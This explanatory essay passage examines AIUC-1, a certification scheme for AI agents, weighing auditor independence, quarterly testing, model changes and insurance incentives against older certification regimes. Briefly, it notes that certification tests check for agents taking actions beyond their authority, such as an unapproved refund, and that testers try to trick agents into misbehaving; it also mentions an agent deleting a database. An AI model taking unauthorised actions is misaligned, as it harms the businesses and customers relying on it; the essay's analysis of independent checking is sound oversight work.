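AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to an international body that monitors the financial system, describes how certification works. An accredited outside auditor examines the vendor's policies and safeguards. AIUC tests the agent, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. In the tests, AIUC checks for harmful or off-topic answers, invented facts, and actions the agent had no authority to take, such as an unapproved refund. Testers also try to trick the agent into misbehaving. Schellman (2026), the first accredited auditor, says there are thousands of test scenarios.

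The standard requires outside tests at least every three months, much more often than TRUSTe's annual rechecks. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company with a certified agent, the certificate lasts 12 months and depends on those tests continuing.

The most useful independent assessment of AIUC-1 is Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor chooses its auditor and, because the standard does not define "AI agent", also decides which of its products to certify. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, which the rated companies pay for, so the vendor apparently pays for certification too.

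The public can see that an agent has passed, but apparently not how well it did. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public registry. Zeltser advises buyers to ask the vendor for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. For the Riemann proof, by contrast, outsiders could download everything and repeat the checks.

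The standard's published requirements contain no rule that a change of model voids the certificate. The vendor must document which changes need approval, test those changes internally and name the person who approves them. AIUC recommends more than this to banks in its submission, which lists a new model version among the changes that should lead a bank to reassess the affected safeguards. If a vendor changes its model every month and outsiders test it every three months, two in three versions never get an outside test.

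ISO 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages its AI, and certification does not test how an agent behaves. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit and a certificate valid for three years. The safety-testing company UL also offers a mark for AI products. According to AI CERTs, which sells professional qualifications and is a weak source for these details, UL's certificate lasts three years with annual visits, and a change to the product can lead to suspension. For agents, allowing suspension after a change would be a better rule than waiting for the next scheduled test.

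### How AIUC-1 compares with Gujarat

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | The vendor |
| Who pays the auditor? | The plant | A central fund | Apparently the vendor |
| Can a strict auditor lose the client? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does anyone else test the product? | Occasionally, the regulator | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | AIUC, for every agent |

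AIUC-1 resembles the old rules in how the auditor is chosen. It improves on them because AIUC also tests the agents itself, so a lenient auditor alone cannot get a bad agent through. But AIUC is much less independent than the engineers in Gujarat. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to go with them. Schellman explains in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that AIUC's team also helps applicants find and fix weaknesses before certification. This probably makes the agents safer, but it means AIUC then judges work it has helped with.

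Nobody seems to have published a study like Edelman's that compares how often certified and uncertified AI agents fail. The evidence on AIUC-1 so far consists of descriptions of the process, mostly from companies that sell the certification or have bought it.

### Expertise, reputation and liability

The best argument for outside checks is that the certifier can read evidence the user cannot. Sensiba, another AIUC-1 auditor, says the standard requires auditors to review the agent's code, settings and logs. A small shop could not pay for such an audit alone, but when a vendor pays for one, thousands of its customers may benefit.

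Even an expert audit does not help if it covers the wrong thing. A certificate for an agent that builds websites covers the agent's safeguards and the tests it passed, but not the booking site that the agent built for the shop. Similarly, AIUC tells banks that a supplier's certificates do not show that the bank's own setup is safe. Zeltser also warns that vendors can meet some of the safety requirements with documents alone.

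Certifiers that depend on repeat business have a reason to protect their reputations, but whether this makes them strict depends on whose opinion brings in the business. In Gujarat the plants chose the auditors, so an auditor gained by being known as lenient. TRUSTe kept attracting members for years while, by Edelman's measure, the untrustworthy share of its member sites rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006. AIUC-1's customers are mostly companies selling to large businesses, whose security teams can question a weak certificate. Those teams may keep the certifier honest in a way that small shops cannot.

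Liability could be a stronger safeguard. According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders argue that insuring certified agents gives the company a reason to certify strictly, because it would lose money when those agents fail. Suppose an insurer charges $3,000 a year to cover a possible loss of $100,000. An agent with a 1% yearly chance of causing that loss costs the insurer $1,000 a year on average, leaving a profit of $2,000. An agent with a 5% chance costs $5,000 a year on average, so the insurer loses $2,000.

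The argument fails if someone else pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and does not take on the full underwriting risk. At a 15% commission, it would earn $450 on either agent in the example. The partner would then have a stronger reason than AIUC to insist on strict tests, and AIUC would be strict mainly to keep the partner.

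Insurance also works only for harm that somebody discovers and claims for, so an insurer has less reason to look for faults that users can't easily see. The loss is obvious if an agent deletes a database, but there may be no claim for years if it leaves customers' phone numbers open to strangers, as happened on Lovable and Moltbook before outside researchers looked.

AIUC recommends that banks keep a record for each AI system showing the version covered, the date and scope of the tests, any unresolved problems, and whether the system is approved, suspended or due for reassessment. If a public label carried the same details, a shop owner without technical knowledge could read the date and status, and could at least avoid relying on a check of a version no longer in use.
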